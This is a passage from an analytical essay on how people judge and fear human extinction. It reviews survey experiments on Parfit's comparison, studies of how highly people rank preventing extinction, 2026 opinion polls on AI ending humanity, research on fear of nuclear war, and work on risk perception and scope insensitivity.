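Schubert and colleagues explain the basic result by saying that people feel strongly for the victims and so focus on the immediate death and suffering. By that measure, killing 80% of people is almost as bad as killing everyone. They designed the zebra and sterilization versions to test this explanation, expecting people to feel less for a dying zebra than for a dying human, and less for somebody who can't have children than for somebody who is killed. They also think people overlook the long-term consequences. The reminder mostly spelled out what participants could have worked out themselves, yet the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad was more than twice as high with it.

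The evidence that people overlook the future is better than the evidence about their feelings. Many people may value zebras mainly as a species and care little about any particular zebra, in which case their answers are weak evidence of how they feel towards human victims. The sterilization version is closer to the human case, but its effect was not statistically significant in the American sample. Also, if everyone became sterile, the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to look after them, which would not happen if 20% of people could still have children. So a participant who cared only about people already alive might still have thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse.

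Participants might have taken the reminder as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted. But half the British participants and about 60% of the Americans who read it still thought the step to 80% dead was greater, so their answer can't be due simply to forgetting about the future.

The utopia version produced the largest effect, but it changed several things at once. Participants were told that the future would be wonderful, that recovery was guaranteed, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. In a talk about the research, *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert (2018) called this a very strong manipulation and said it wasn't obvious that a milder version would persuade as many people. He also suggested that participants in the basic version may have doubted that humanity would recover from losing 80% of its people, or that its future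 would be good. In another preliminary study he mentions, people expected the future to be slightly worse than the present, while the 183 Americans in the published study expected it to be about as good or slightly better.

The researchers put the main question only to people who gave the expected ranking, which excluded 17% of the British participants in the basic version. Schubert said in his talk that online surveys always attract some puzzling answers and that he would not read much into them. The Oxford students' answers are harder to dismiss, because a third of those given the basic version were excluded. Some of them may have thought extinction better than a ruined world with a few survivors. The exclusions do not explain the main findings, however. If we count every British participant, the share finding extinction uniquely bad is still 19% in the basic version and 67% in the utopia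 version.

The study counts people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" only if they judge the difference between losing 80% of people and extinction to be greater than the difference between no catastrophe and losing 80%. The question doesn't measure how bad they think either outcome is. Suppose someone thinks that losing 80% of people would be 100 units bad and that extinction would be 190. The study would not count this person as finding extinction uniquely bad, because going from that loss to extinction adds only 90 units, yet they consider extinction nearly twice as bad as a catastrophe that kills more than 6 billion people.

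Among people committed to reducing existential risk, 86% judged extinction uniquely bad even when the question didn't mention a good future, though only 28 of them answered that version. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may be a key motive for taking up the cause. That is plausible, but people also encounter Parfit's argument after joining the cause, so the commitment could have come before the judgement. The researchers surveyed them only once, so they couldn't establish the order.

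Schubert and colleagues measured participants' judgements, but did not ask how frightened they were or measure their arousal. They inferred that people feel strongly for the victims from the way judgements changed between versions. If they are right, most people do have a strong feeling about extinction, but it is for the people who would die.

### Preventing extinction or improving healthcare?

A person can think extinction terrible and still want the government to spend its money on something else. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, using four studies in the United States and one in China. The studies ran between July 2022 and March 2024, so they don't measure what people think in 2026.

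Between 66% and 70% of participants in the three surveys said that extinction within about a century would be bad, and between 7% and 9% said it would be good. The rest, more than a fifth in each survey, said it would be neither. When the researchers gave American participants a list of possible reasons for thinking extinction bad, the ones participants endorsed most strongly included the pain of the people dying, the loss of all human progress and a failure to protect future generations. This is consistent with Schubert and colleagues' findings, because the list itself reminded participants of these reasons. It suggests that people recognize the loss of the future as a reason once somebody mentions it.

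Whether people call prevention a priority depends heavily on what the alternatives are. Asked about it on its own, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. They thought that the world spent about 2% of its income on this and that it should spend 11% (both figures are medians). But when another 251 Americans ranked eight social aims, with 1 as the most important, extinction came sixth:

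| Aim | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.6 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.8 |
| Improving education | 3.5 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.2 |
| Improving law and order | 5.1 |
| Reducing the risk of human extinction | 5.3 |
| Improving transportation | 5.9 |
| Reducing the risk of car crashes | 6.7 |

People disagreed a good deal about how bad extinction is, which the average rank doesn't show. Their ranks for it varied even more than random ranking would have produced, which suggests that many people put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

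People ranked preventing extinction low even though they did not think extinction was almost impossible. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%, although the difference between the two countries was not statistically significant. Of the Americans asked, 92% said that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. But when Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became the very highest priority, the median answers were 30% in the United States and 40% in China.

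In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, the researchers tried to lower this threshold. They first asked half of the participants to imagine a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and to say how likely it would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. They hoped that starting with a city would make it more obvious how much larger extinction is. The median threshold for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%. But when these participants weighed preventing extinction against healthcare, education and other aims, they gave it no more priority than the other participants did.

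In a further experiment, the researchers spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching some participants to calculate expected value, which is how good or bad an outcome would be multiplied by its probability. For example, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, so it is better than saving one life for certain. The lesson did not change the threshold or the priority people gave to extinction, but it unintentionally lowered their median estimate of how likely extinction was from 12% to 5%.

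Coleman and colleagues conclude that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. Both experiments used a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the other social aim) to +3 (strongly favouring the prevention of extinction). The control group averaged 0.54 in one experiment and −0.68 in the other. The experiments used different samples and asked different questions before the scale, and the size of the gap suggests that something in the samples or the wording matters a good deal, even though these two lessons did not.

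The participants in all of these studies volunteered, mostly through online platforms, and may not be typical of their countries. Better samples may settle some of these questions. The Oregon Research Institute's project *The End of the World*, which began in May 2025, plans nationally representative surveys that allow for the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or even welcome it.

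### When would the usual answer be a mistake?

Whether most people are wrong about Parfit's comparison depends on what makes extinction bad, and philosophers give three main answers.

Some people think extinction is bad only because of how it happens. A war that killed everyone would be terrible because of the suffering and the lives cut short, but extinction would not be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children. Jan Narveson, a utilitarian who thinks we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create happy people, takes this view. On this view, the usual answer to Parfit's comparison is correct. In a world of 8 billion people, a catastrophe that kills 80% takes 6.4 billion lives, and killing everyone takes another 1.6 billion, so going from no deaths to 80% is much worse than going from 80% to everyone.

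Others, including Parfit, hold that extinction is also bad because of what would be lost afterwards, such as future happiness or achievements. Here the usual answer may be a mistake, but it depends on how much would be lost and on whether humanity would recover from losing 80%. We can set this out with some simple algebra. Let *d* be the badness of a billion deaths, *F* the badness of losing humanity's future, and *r* the probability that the survivors recover. If we assume that they lose the whole future when they fail to recover, then:

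step from no catastrophe to 80% dead = 6.4*d* + (1 − *r*)*F*

step from 80% dead to everyone dead = 1.6*d* + *rF*

The step to everyone dead is greater only if (2*r* − 1)*F* is more than 4.8*d*. With a 90% chance of recovery, losing the future would have to be worse than 6 billion deaths, which Parfit would certainly have accepted. But if the chance of recovery is 50% or less, 2*r* − 1 is zero or negative, and the step to 80% dead is greater however valuable the future is. So someone who agrees with Parfit about the value of the future might still give the usual answer, because they think losing 80% of people would probably end civilization anyway. The utopia version removes this doubt by guaranteeing recovery, which may be one reason most people who read it found extinction uniquely bad.

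The size of *F* depends partly on whether adding happy people makes the world better. Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans about this, and their average answer was close to neutral, at 4.5 out of 7. Someone who thinks adding happy people doesn't make the world better can still care about the future for other reasons. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report that people prefer a longer human history with fewer people alive at once, for example a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter one with more. They take this as evidence that people want humanity to continue for its own sake, not only for the welfare of the people in it.

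Some philosophers think it would be better if humanity came to an end. David Benatar, the best known of them, argues that coming into existence is always a harm, but he opposes killing and wants humanity to die out by having no more children. Someone with his view would think that the deaths in a catastrophe are bad but that the absence of people afterwards is an improvement. They would agree with the majority that the step to 80% dead is greater, but they might deny that everyone dying is the worst of the three outcomes.

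It is hard to know how many of the 7% to 9% who told Coleman and colleagues that extinction would be good hold a view like this. A commenter on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, which invited philosophers to take a survey, pointed out that calling a world without humanity good is different from calling it better than a world with humanity. Someone who thinks a world without humanity would be less bad than ours might tick "good" if the only options were "good", "bad" and "neither".

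The usual answer to Parfit's comparison is a mistake only if the lost future matters a great deal and humanity would probably recover from losing 80% of its people. Some people may also be mistaken by their own standards. In Britain, the share who found extinction uniquely bad was 27 percentage points higher among participants who were reminded of the long-term future than among those who weren't. Leaving aside those who only gave the answer they thought the reminder was hinting at, roughly a quarter of participants cared enough about the long-term future to change their answer, but didn't think of it unprompted.

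The low ranking of preventing extinction among social aims is harder to defend, even for someone who cares only about people who will actually live. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to an expected 400 million deaths, and it would be strange to rank this below law and order just because future generations don't count. A better defence is that people might think healthcare spending reliably does good, while nobody knows how to reduce the risk of extinction by much. Coleman and colleagues did not ask about this in enough detail to find out. Another is that many people find probabilities difficult, so some who answered "5%" may have meant only that extinction is possible but unlikely.

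These disagreements also affect who might reasonably be calm about extinction. People who agree with Parfit think most of the badness lies in the centuries without people afterwards, and fear fits those centuries less clearly than it fits the process of going extinct. So the people who judge extinction worst may also have the best excuse for not fearing most of what they think is bad about it.

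## How frightened are people of human extinction?

An excuse for being calm about extinction matters only if people are calm. Most of the recent evidence comes from opinion polls about artificial intelligence (AI), because public warnings in September 2026 led several American pollsters to ask whether AI might wipe out humanity. The best evidence about an earlier threat comes from studies of people's fear of nuclear war in the 1980s.

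Some pollsters ask how likely AI is to destroy humanity, others ask how concerned people are that it might, and a few ask how afraid people are of things AI might do. Journalists often report the answers to all three questions as fear.

### How likely do people think it is?

From 13 to 15 September 2026, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity: 17% thought this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate risk. Current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were in the news at the time for warning that AI could kill everyone, which may have influenced the answers.

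A month later, from 9 to 13 October, ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from a panel that Ipsos recruits by random sampling. They asked about several possible consequences of the growth of AI. The table shows how many saw a high risk of each, as reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Possible consequence | Share who see a high risk |
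|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappearing | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Extinction ranked last, but a third of Americans still saw a high risk of it, including 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans.

These answers are much gloomier than the ones Coleman and colleagues collected between 2022 and 2024, when the median American put the chance of extinction within a century, from any cause, at 5%. Opinion may have changed since then, but both results could be accurate even if it hasn't, because someone might reasonably call a 5% chance of everyone dying a "high risk". Most people would say the same about a 5% chance of a plane crashing, and would refuse to board.

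Some people also probably didn't mean their answer literally. In the same poll, only 17% said that AI was "extremely" bad for society. Even if all of them saw a high risk of extinction, about half of the people who saw that risk must have described AI more mildly or even called it good. Some of them were probably judging what AI does today, not what it might do later. Others may have ticked "high risk" mainly to show that they dislike AI.

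Questions about the likelihood of extinction measure what people believe will happen, not how bad they think it would be, let alone how they feel about it. The 7% to 9% of people who told Coleman and colleagues that extinction would be good could think it just as likely as anyone else does. The headline of Landymore's (2026) article on the Politico poll, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presents an estimate of risk as terror. The Express Tribune's headline for the same poll, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), is much more accurate.

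### What does "concerned" mean?

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% of American adults said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

The wording makes it easy to say yes, because someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can consistently be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. Like "worried", "concerned" can mean either an attitude or an emotion. Someone who answers "very concerned" might have lain awake over it the night before, or might never have felt alarmed and simply think that the government should deal with the problem.

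The International Business Times headline *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) is a fair report of Quinnipiac's result if "fear" means only fearing that something will happen. But many readers will take it to mean that three quarters of Americans are frightened.

Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so on their own. 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. Many of those concerned about survival may therefore be picturing an attack by other people, such as terrorists or a hostile government. Such an attack is easier to fear than the end of humanity, because it has culprits and victims.

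Two other polls asked about worry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This question is not about extinction, since an AI system could harm many people without coming close to killing everyone. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* does cover extinction. It reports that in 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned.

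Liberals and conservatives have heard much the same news about AI, and extinction would kill them all. Liberals may really have become more alarmed, but agreeing with warnings about AI may also have become partly a way of disagreeing with President Trump, who has called them a hoax. Not all polls show this political divide. In the Politico poll, 17% of voters on the right and 17% on the left said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the most extreme answer.

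Three of these polls give surprisingly similar results for the stronger answers. Quinnipiac found 38% very concerned, Politico found 37% who saw at least a significant risk, and ABC and its partners found 33% who saw a high risk. These may be different kinds of people, so we can't safely conclude that just over a third of Americans take the danger seriously. Somebody might see a high risk without being very concerned, or be very concerned about a risk they consider small.

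A Russian poll shows another way a question can mention fear without measuring it. The polling company Russian Field and the science website Naked Science surveyed 1,800 Russian adults online from 3 to 6 November 2026. They asked whether fears that AI might escape human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 18% called these fears definitely justified, 41% rather justified, and 31% exaggerated. The share calling them justified rose from 49% among people under 30 to 68% among those over 60.

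The pollsters asked Russians whether the fear of losing control of AI is justified, which is close to asking whether it is fitting. The newspaper opens by reporting that most Russians have this fear, but someone can think a fear is justified without feeling it, just as we can agree that a friend is right to be nervous about an operation while feeling calm ourselves. Losing control of AI is also not the same as extinction, though it might lead to it.

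### Asking people how afraid they are

Chapman University in California comes closer to asking about the emotion. Since 2014, its researchers have regularly asked Americans how afraid they are of each item on a long list of possible fears. In 2025 they asked 1,015 adults about 67 fears. People could answer "very afraid", "afraid", "slightly afraid" or "not afraid", and the published percentages combine the first two answers.

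More than 1,200 people answered a survey about their fears in spring 2026. Corrupt government officials ranked first, as usual, followed by another world war. AI harming the political process was third, frightening 51.9% of respondents, and AI hurting the economy was seventh, at 49.7%. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* mentions three more AI fears in the top 25: that it will harm the environment, replace people at work and damage personal relationships.

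None of these five fears is about extinction. The closest items in the reports are another world war and Iran using nuclear weapons, and a person might fear either without thinking about the end of humanity. So the Chapman survey results don't show how many Americans are afraid that AI will kill everyone, although people often cite them as evidence that Americans are frightened of AI. Even the Marketplace presenter made the leap to extinction, joking that her colleague was talking about "AI destroying the world", although she had heard only about politics and the economy.

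The ranking is also less dramatic than it looks. The headline of *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) compares fear of AI with fear of a loved one getting cancer. The comparison is based on the 51.9% who fear AI harming politics and the 51.8% who fear a loved one becoming seriously ill. In a sample of about 1,200, that difference is roughly one person. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* points out that the margin of error, 3.79 percentage points, is too large to rank the third to tenth fears definitively. Even a large difference would show only that more people were afraid of AI, not that anyone feared it more than a loved one's illness.

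Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) already lists AI replacing people in the workforce, which frightened 49.2%, although Popular Science writes that the researchers first included questions about AI in 2026. Almost the same share, 49.7%, feared AI hurting the economy a year later. AI may have entered the top ten partly because the researchers added new questions about it, and not because people suddenly became more afraid.

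More basically, we don't know what people mean when they tick "afraid". In 2025, 69.1% said they were afraid of corrupt government officials, but only 41.2% said they were afraid of becoming seriously ill. It's hard to believe that this difference reflects felt alarm. Someone waiting for biopsy results has a dry mouth and a pounding heart, while the thought of a corrupt official is more likely to make people angry. People probably also consider how common a problem is, and many think corruption is already everywhere. So "afraid" in this survey seems to cover disapproval and worry as well as fear, and a high score for AI could mean any of them.

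The same ambiguity would affect a question about extinction. If Chapman's researchers added "human extinction" to their list and 50% ticked "afraid", we would know that those people were willing to call themselves afraid of it, but not whether they had ever felt frightened. It would be better to ask about particular experiences, such as losing sleep over extinction in the past month or feeling one's heart race when thinking about it.

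### What people felt and did about nuclear war

Of the earlier threats, researchers have studied nuclear war the most. In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed research on what ordinary Americans believed, felt and did about it. The typical person thought a nuclear war was not very likely but expected to die in one if it happened. When people imagined it, they mostly pictured material destruction, such as ruined buildings, and said less about what would happen to human beings. They said they seldom worried about it. Most supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both superpowers, but few did anything to bring one about.

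Fiske's findings suggest, but don't establish, that people can judge something dreadful without being frightened of it. People expected nuclear war to be dreadful, yet they rarely worried about it and carried on with their lives. But they also thought it unlikely, which could explain why they seldom worried. How often people worry is also different from how strongly they feel when they do. Someone who thinks about nuclear war twice a year, and is terrified for ten minutes each time, would truthfully say that they seldom worry about it. And because Fiske drew on many separate studies, her evidence about beliefs and her evidence about feelings sometimes came from different people.

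American pollsters have long asked people to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list. In *The Perceived Threat of Nuclear War, Salience, and Open Questions* (1986), Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick found that few people named nuclear war, although many rated it a serious problem when interviewers asked about it directly.

The direct question might exaggerate concern, because it reminds people of something they rarely think about and would feel odd calling nuclear war unimportant. Or the open question might understate concern, because it prompts people to name a current problem, such as unemployment or rising prices. A person could be deeply afraid of nuclear war and still answer "inflation". So a low figure on an open question shows that the threat is rarely at the front of people's minds, but it doesn't show that they are unafraid of it.

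All the American polls on AI and extinction described above asked about it directly. If the pattern is the same as for nuclear war, far fewer than 73% of Americans would bring up AI and human survival unprompted. An international survey by Public First in June comes a little closer to testing this, because it compared AI with other worries. Just over a third of the more than 18,000 people polled in 15 countries ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, which put it ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). But "AI development" also covers unemployment and fake videos, so the share with extinction in mind could be much smaller.

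Researchers have also asked people who work on AI to describe their concerns in their own words. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, themes in the answers include misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%), and the full title includes the answer "Our survey suggests not". This inference is weak for the same reason as before, since a researcher who wrote about misinformation was not denying that AI might kill everyone. We also can't learn much about the general public from the views of AI researchers.

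### Savings as a trace of the threat

How people use their money might be better evidence than what they tell pollsters. The economist Joel Slemrod looked for signs of the nuclear threat in how much people saved. He reasoned that saving makes sense only if you expect to be alive to spend the money. Suppose a bank pays 3% interest and you think there is a 1% chance each year of a war that would kill you or make your savings worthless. Then £100 saved for a year is worth 0.99 × £103, or about £102, on average. The threat reduces your expected return from 3% to about 2%, so you have more reason to spend the money now.

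In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), Slemrod found that Americans saved less when the Doomsday Clock was closer to midnight. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moves the clock closer to midnight when its experts think the danger has grown. Slemrod later compared countries and found that people saved less where more of the population expected a world war.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. The Bulletin had changed the clock only about a dozen times by then, and the clock reflects the opinion of experts, who may have been more or less worried than the public. Other things that affect saving, such as taxes, pensions and inflation, also changed over the same years and differ between countries. Some countries may have had both low savings and gloomy citizens for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

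Even if Slemrod was right, his titles are slightly misleading, because his argument doesn't depend on anyone feeling afraid. A calm person who believed there was a 1% chance of war each year would have the same reason to save less. Fear might even make people save more, since frightened people sometimes put money aside for an emergency. Low saving would therefore be a sign that people believed in the danger and acted on that belief, as Davis's driver does when he calmly brakes.

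Savings could still help us interpret the 2026 polls. If 17% of American adults really believe that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, and expect it within a few decades, they have little reason to pay into a pension. Researchers could ask the same people about extinction and about their retirement savings. If those who gave the most extreme answer saved as much as others of similar age and income, we would have some reason to doubt that they meant it, although they might also save out of habit or in case they were wrong.

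### How well established is the gap?

Around two thirds or more of Americans think extinction would be bad, and 38% are very concerned that AI might threaten human survival. The difference of about 30 percentage points doesn't measure how many people judge extinction bad without being troubled by it, because the figures come from different people in different years, and the second is only about AI. Someone who thinks that extinction would be terrible but that AI could never cause it has no reason to be concerned about AI, so their lack of concern doesn't show a gap between judgement and feeling.

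The 2026 polls mostly measured concern or perceived likelihood. The Chapman survey measured fear, but its AI questions covered dangers other than extinction. Schubert and colleagues and Coleman and colleagues measured judgements in detail, but not fear. Few studies have measured both in the same people, so we don't know how common it is to judge extinction terrible and feel nothing about it.

There is better evidence that people seldom worry about extinction. Americans in the 1980s said they seldom worried about nuclear war, and few brought it up unprompted. But people who seldom worry may still be afraid, just as a woman can be afraid of snakes while she is asleep, and they may feel alarm when something reminds them of the danger. They may also be calm because they avoid the thought or don't fully believe what they told the pollster.

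People's actions on nuclear war also didn't match their stated views, since most who favoured a freeze did little to achieve one. For AI, the evidence so far is mostly about which policies people support. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, more than the 73% who were concerned about human survival. Given several options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. So people don't need to be very concerned about extinction to support action against the risks of AI. But agreeing with a pollster is easy, and these answers don't show whether anyone would change their vote or give up money for AI safety.

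These polls don't show that the people who judge extinction worst are the calmest. People who answer "high risk" may never have considered Parfit's argument about the lost future, and too few people accept it for national polls to include many of them.

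## Why does fear not grow with the size of the loss?

Many people may judge extinction terrible but seldom feel alarmed by it because judgement and fear respond to different things. When we judge a danger, we can consider how many people it would kill and how likely it is. According to some psychologists, fear depends more on how vividly we can picture the danger, how soon we expect it, and whether we have experienced anything like it.

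### Risk as feelings

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) brings together much of the evidence for this view. It argues that people evaluate a risk and also react to it emotionally. The evaluation and the emotion influence each other but have partly different causes, and when they conflict, the emotion often determines what the person does. Many people are terrified of flying and relaxed about driving, even though they know driving is more dangerous.

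Vividness is one of these causes. We react more strongly to reading that a lorry crushed a man's skull than to reading that he suffered fatal injuries in a road accident, although he dies in both cases. People in one experiment would pay more for flight insurance covering death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance covering death from "all possible causes", even though the second policy includes terrorism. Like "all possible causes", the phrase "human extinction" covers many things, such as wars, pandemics, asteroids and AI, so it doesn't suggest any particular scene. If vividness matters this much, one specific way of going extinct might frighten people more than extinction in general, although it must be less likely.

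Fear also depends on how near the danger is. In a 1971 experiment, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told people that they would receive a strong electric shock in 3, 6 or 12 minutes. Those with 12 minutes to wait had a lower average heart rate than the others. In another study, nine students agreed to tell a joke in front of their class the following week for $1, and six of them backed out when the time came. None of the 49 who had refused changed their minds. The waits in these studies were minutes or days, so they don't show how fear changes over decades. But they suggest that even someone who expects extinction within ten years might feel little alarm today.

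The probability of a harm seems to have little effect on how much people fear it. In experiments where people waited for a possible shock, their arousal was much the same at every stated probability except zero. In a study described by Loewenstein and colleagues, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid an unpleasant outcome. When the probability of losing $20 rose from 1% to 99%, the amount people would pay rose from $1 to $18. For a brief, painful shock, the same change raised it only from $7 to $10. One explanation is that people react to a mental picture of the shock, and the picture is the same at 1% as at 99%.

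This makes it harder to explain people's calm about extinction by their belief that it is unlikely. If fear of extinction worked like fear of a shock, the 5% chance that the median American gave Coleman and colleagues would be nearly as frightening as a 50% chance. People who remain calm at 5% may be treating the chance as zero, or may have no picture of extinction to react to. But a shock is also easier to fear because it is only minutes away and will hurt the person waiting for it.

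Fear can still depend on how bad an outcome is, since the prospect of a stronger shock did produce more arousal. But a stronger shock is worse for the person receiving it, while extinction is worse than an ordinary fatal accident mainly because everyone else dies too. I would lose my own life in either case, so if extinction frightens me more, it must be because I care about other people or about what would be lost with them.

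### How feelings shape the judgement of risk

Feelings also affect judgements. People use the affect heuristic when they judge how risky or beneficial something is by the feeling it evokes. *Risk Perception and Affect* (2006) describes it as reliance on instinctive reactions to danger, in contrast to logical and scientific analysis.

The main evidence, which Loewenstein and colleagues report, is that people tend to think risky things bring few benefits, because someone who dislikes an activity tends to rate it as both dangerous and useless. In reality, risks and benefits tend to go together, because we put up with dangerous activities only if they are useful.

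Someone who enjoys using an AI system every day might therefore think it unlikely to destroy humanity, while someone who dislikes AI for taking jobs might think it likely, though neither feeling has much to do with extinction. This may partly explain why polls about AI and extinction are hard to interpret. The affect heuristic could also keep calm people calm, because those who feel no alarm about a danger may conclude that it is small. But the heuristic mostly concerns how risky something seems, so a person could feel comfortable with AI and still believe that extinction would be the worst thing that could happen.

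### Do feelings keep up with the numbers?

Scope insensitivity is the finding that concern or willingness to pay hardly rises as the number harmed rises. In the best-known example, from the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much their households would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of ponds of waste oil, where they would drown. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, a second group read 20,000 and a third read 200,000. The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

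On average, people offered only a tenth more to save a hundred times as many birds. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues later suggested that people picture one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and offer an amount that reflects how the picture makes them feel. The number of birds barely changes that picture, just as the probability of a shock barely changes how people picture the shock.

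The study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out that the survey also described the dead birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population, so someone who cared mainly about the species could reasonably have thought the three losses similar. Money is also an imperfect measure of feeling, because a person who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds probably can't afford $8,000 to save 200,000. And each person saw only one of the numbers, so nobody said that 200,000 dead birds were hardly worse than 2,000.

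The psychologist Paul Slovic has studied the same problem with human deaths. In a 1997 paper, David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Those answers imply spending about $1,111 per life in the first case and $100 in the second.

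They called this "psychophysical numbing", by analogy with the senses. Lighting a candle makes a big difference in a dark room and hardly any in a bright one, and one more death may likewise make less difference to us when many people are already dying. But these answers may also show that people care about proportions. If so, extinction should stand out, because it is the loss of 100% of humanity. The idea that each further death matters a little less than the one before can't explain why the death of the last survivors might seem special.

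Psychologists also claim that we feel more for one identified person than for many anonymous ones, which they call the identifiable victim effect. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) gave participants $5 for completing a survey and then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. The effect might explain why people can be calm about extinction, since its billions of victims are anonymous.

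More recent evidence casts doubt on the identifiable victim effect. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people as a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed and accepted their plan before they collected the data. They found practically no difference between donations to the identified child and to statistical victims. Their donations were hypothetical, whereas Small and colleagues used real money, which may have affected the result. But an earlier meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley had also found a small average effect, so the effect isn't a reliable explanation for why people are calm about extinction.

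These studies measured what people would give or require, and none measured fear, so they are better evidence about pity and priorities than about fear. It's plausible that fear for other people also rises slowly with their number, but that needs separate testing.

### A worked example

If the strength of our feeling about a loss grew as the square root of the number of deaths, then in a world of 8 billion people, 7.92 billion deaths would produce √0.99, or about 99.5%, of the feeling that extinction would produce. The last 80 million deaths would add only about 0.5%, while the first 80 million would produce √0.01, or 10%. The square root is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how feelings grow across anything like this range.

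The table compares this with two other assumptions. In the first row, feeling is proportional to the number of deaths. In the last row, the exponent is about 0.02, which we get by fitting a curve to the $80 and $88 in the bird study.

| How feeling grows | First 7.92 billion deaths | Last 80 million deaths | Feeling about extinction compared with one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to deaths | 99% | 1% | 8 billion times as strong |
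| As the square root of deaths | 99.5% | 0.5% | About 89,000 times as strong |
| As deaths to the power 0.02 | 99.98% | 0.02% | About 1.6 times as strong |

The square root makes little difference to Parfit's comparison between losing 99% of people and losing everyone. Even if our feelings were proportional to the number of deaths, going from 99% to everyone would account for only 1% of the total feeling. It matters more that the calculation leaves out people who would have lived later.

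Suppose humanity would recover from losing 99% of its people, and extinction would also prevent 800 billion future lives. If we felt the loss of those lives as we feel deaths, so that our feeling grew with the square root of the combined total, the first 7.92 billion deaths would produce only about 10% of the feeling that extinction would. The remaining deaths and the lost future lives would produce the other 90%. So someone whose feelings grow slowly with numbers could still feel that extinction was uniquely bad, as long as they felt something for the people who would never be born.

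Scope insensitivity also can't explain why somebody would feel less about extinction than about one person's death, or about losing a finger. In every row of the last column, extinction produces a stronger feeling than a single death. If feelings rise slowly with numbers, that could explain only why extinction isn't much more frightening than a large war. To explain the weaker feeling, we have to return to how vivid and near the danger is, or to whether the person believes in it.

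### Danger we have read about

Nobody has lived through human extinction, so we know about it only from descriptions. Elke Weber, one of Loewenstein's co-authors, argues in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) that global warming did not yet scare people because most of them knew it from statistics. She thinks we can come to feel at risk through personal experience or by thinking about what experts tell us, and that experience is more effective.

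Insurance decisions provide some support for this. People are much more likely to insure against floods or earthquakes if they or somebody they know has been in one. Loewenstein and colleagues note that this holds even among people who think a future disaster equally likely, so experience seems to do more than change people's estimates of the likelihood.

However, in one of Weber's own examples, a rare bad outcome influenced people more when they read about it than when they discovered it for themselves. She and two colleagues let people choose between two decks of cards. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other, nine cards out of ten paid $10 and the tenth paid nothing, so the average was also $9. Some people learned this by drawing as many cards as they liked from both decks before choosing, and 24% of them chose the certain $9. Among people who instead saw a pie chart of the payments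 and their probabilities, 72% chose it.

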